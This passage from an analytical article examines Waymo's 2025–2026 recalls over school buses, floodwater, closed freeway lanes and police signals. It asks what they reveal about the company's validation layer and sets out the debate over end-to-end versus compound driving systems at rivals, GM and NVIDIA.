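The incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Austin school district in Texas told NHTSA of five more in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these might have involved cars still waiting for the update. But a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update was complete, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.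 Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on the other side of an undivided road, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo.

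The car was right to stop, but a remote assistant's mistake led it to drive on. Remote assistants are useful because they can restart a car that has stopped unnecessarily, but their mistakes can also restart one that has stopped for a good reason. It would be safer to require stronger evidence for telling the car to drive on than for telling it to stay, such as confirmation from a second assistant or a clear view of the retracted stop arm.

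### Floodwater, closed lanes and a police officer

By the end of November 2026, Waymo had issued four more recalls over how its cars respond to something on the road. The table lists them with the school-bus recall.

| Recall | Vehicles | What cars did | Stated cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Keeping clear of priority vehicles overrode staying stopped | Software update |
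| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | The car may not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending when filed |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Avoiding other hazards took priority, or the car didn't recognise the zone | Software update, more use of planned-closure data |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Failure to recognise and avoid closed lanes | No freeway driving; remedy pending |
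| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for a police officer | The officer was out of view for a moment | Software update |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and continued at a lower speed. As an interim response, Waymo used weather data and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This location prior can only make the cars more careful, but it does not help a car that meets unexpected water on an approved road.

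The construction-zone recall shows that such a restriction may not be enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars found out about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down whenever they might be in one.

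All the cars run much the same software, so if one makes a mistake at a given set of cones, the next to arrive is likely to make it too. Mobileye calls such mistakes reproducible errors. Human drivers make different mistakes, and eight of them usually don't make the same one on the same day.

Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three cars involved on 9 November entered lanes that workers had marked with cones.

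In another incident, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were driving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then halted freeway trips in its other markets. It says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

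The last recall in the table did follow a collision. A Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's August post gives police hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model can interpret. But understanding the signal isn't enough if the car doesn't remember it. In temporal logic, the missing requirement might read

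□ [stop signal → (stopped U release)]

which means that after every stop signal, the car stays stopped until someone releases it. The rule needs an exception for an officer who leaves without waving the car on, or the car will wait there for good.

### What the recalls reveal about the validation layer

The three recall reports that give Waymo's explanations in detail, on school buses, floodwater and construction zones, don't mention the validation layer, but they still support some conclusions.

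In the flood case, the car had detected the water, so the fault wasn't a missed detection. In the school bus cases, it was already slowing or stopping, so it had recognised that there was something to stop for. Both were errors in the planned path, and a path check with the right rule and information should have rejected them. The check may have had no rule for the situation, or it may have had one that allowed the movement, such as a rule that accepted a slow drive through water of uncertain depth. Or the information the rule needed may never have reached the check. It isn't clear from the reports which of these happened.

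Another possible explanation for the school bus incidents is that the cars didn't have the layer in its present form in September 2025, since Waymo doesn't say when it introduced the layer. That explanation is weak for the flood, because Waymo had described the layer as part of its driving system four months earlier.

The construction-zone events are harder to interpret. If the car didn't recognise the zone, a layer that relied on the same perception would have had no basis for rejecting the path. The layer could in principle have rejected the path if the car recognised the zone but gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo's "and/or" wording doesn't show how many of the 13 events were of each kind.

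The recalls don't show how often the layer fails, because they record only the bad paths it let through. Public records don't include the paths it stopped, so the same recalls could come from a layer that rejects 99 of every 100 dangerous paths.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, is more critical of how Waymo repairs its software. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he points to the problems with buses, floods and construction zones. In each case, Waymo kept driving after a quick fix and more incidents followed. He asks whether the difficulty of making fixes work is a hidden drawback of moving to end-to-end learning. An engineer can put one rule above another in software with hand-written priorities, but with a learned planner has to change the training data or the rewards and then test whether the new behaviour appears everywhere it should.

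The recall reports don't resolve his question. The school-bus fault looks more like a problem of written rules, because it involved a feature that Waymo's engineers had deliberately designed, but a change in prediction triggered it. The events of October and November, which came after Koopman wrote, strengthen his point about quick fixes because they followed both the June update and the one on 6 November.

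### The case for end-to-end driving

Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use end-to-end learning more extensively and describe their systems as capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Tesla also relies on cameras alone.

Pratik Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors (GM), makes the general case for end-to-end systems in GM's *Compound AI* (2026), although GM prefers a mixed design. A recording of ordinary driving already contains the driver's path, so a network can learn from it without anyone drawing boxes around the objects, and developers can use far more data. The network can also use cues that an object list leaves out, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone. Agarwal expects these systems to adapt better to new places and rare situations.

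He also lists the drawbacks. A pure end-to-end system needs a great deal of data to reach a given level of performance, as Mobileye also argues. When it makes a mistake, engineers can't easily tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but planned badly, and they have no separate parts to test.

Waymo objects to pure end-to-end driving on the basis of its own tests. Thirumalai told Axios that such systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't be refreshed like a web page. Waymo also found that its models perceived the road far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Thirumalai gave no figures for either finding, so readers can't tell how large the differences were or how well Waymo's end-to-end system performed.

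"End-to-end" describes how a network learns to drive, and it doesn't settle what checks the rest of the car contains. Axios doesn't report which ones Tesla, Wayve or Waabi keep, and their absence from the article is no evidence that they have none. Any developer can add a physical check, even to a network that outputs only steering and speed. Ignoring tyre slip, a car with wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and steering angle δ follows a curve of radius

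r = L / tan δ

With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres and a steering angle of 3.3 degrees, the radius is about 50 metres, the same curve as in the earlier example. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, a simple program could reject the command without any information about the network.

Such a program receives only the current command, though, not the car's planned position two seconds later. To test for collisions, it also needs a list of obstacles, which a developer can get by training the network to output one or by running a second detector. On a car with only cameras, the second detector has to use the same images, or at least the same kind of sensor, so darkness or glare can make both it and the network fail. The class-free obstacle check in Perception Simplex needs lidar, so such a car can't use it.

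Waymo's rivals can also cite its recalls in their favor. The school-bus fault arose from the way a designed feature interacted with a new prediction method, and a network without that feature couldn't have failed in quite that way. But a network that imitates human drivers would have learned from people like those in Austin, where five other vehicles passed the bus.

### GM and NVIDIA

GM calls its approach compound AI, a term Mobileye also uses. In GM's version, shared networks turn the sensor data into embeddings, and another component turns those into readable tracks and maps. The path generator uses both. Guardrails then test the path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins.

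This is close to Waymo's design, but GM is more explicit about what the guardrails can use, including the readable tracks and maps. These come from the same shared networks as the path, so if the networks miss a pedestrian, the guardrails may too. GM also uses perception to reward or penalise paths during training, so if perception systematically misses something, a dangerous path could go unpenalised.

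Agarwal thinks adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end network helps but isn't enough, because engineers still can't inspect how the network reached its decision. With readable tracks, they can at least check whether a pedestrian was among the objects the system was tracking. GM plans to derive all its products, from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, from one general system. Improvements to that system would then reach every product, and its blind spots might too. The article gives no measurements of the design's performance.

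The chip company NVIDIA makes a broader product, Halos, which it describes as a safety system of hardware, software, tools and models that protects AI-driven cars "from cloud to car" (NVIDIA, 2026). Halos covers the computers that train the networks, the simulators that test them and the computer in the vehicle. It is therefore a framework for building and testing a car's software, not a direct counterpart to Waymo's path check.

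### Waymo's safety figures and its stake in the argument

Waymo bases its case on its driving record as well as its design. In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, it reported over 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By the following autumn it had passed 200 million miles, and Rivers reported that its figure was 95% fewer serious crashes.

Both figures come from the company, and the comparison depends on which human drivers and roads are the benchmark. Still, the differences are large and cover a long distance. The recalls don't contradict them, because most of the incidents involved caused no crash. Deaths are too rare for the same kind of comparison. About 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads, so an average fleet would have only two or three deaths in 200 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance might be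 much safer than average, or it might be slightly lucky. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

Waymo has a commercial interest in how people read this record. Thirumalai told Axios that he published the August post to counter the idea that better AI offers a shortcut to safe self-driving. Axios points out that if regulators required several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a separate validation layer, Waymo would already have them, while newer companies would need years to catch up. It adds that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but doesn't settle the dispute. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have the opposite interest, because an end-to-end system that needs less mapping and equipment would let them expand faster.

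The crash figures measure the whole service, including the sensors, the maps, the remote assistants and the choice of roads, so they can't show how much the validation layer adds. Waymo could measure this by running the same simulated drives with the layer on and off, then counting the collisions the layer prevents and the needless stops it causes. Waymo already simulates billions of miles, but it reports no such comparison in either post.
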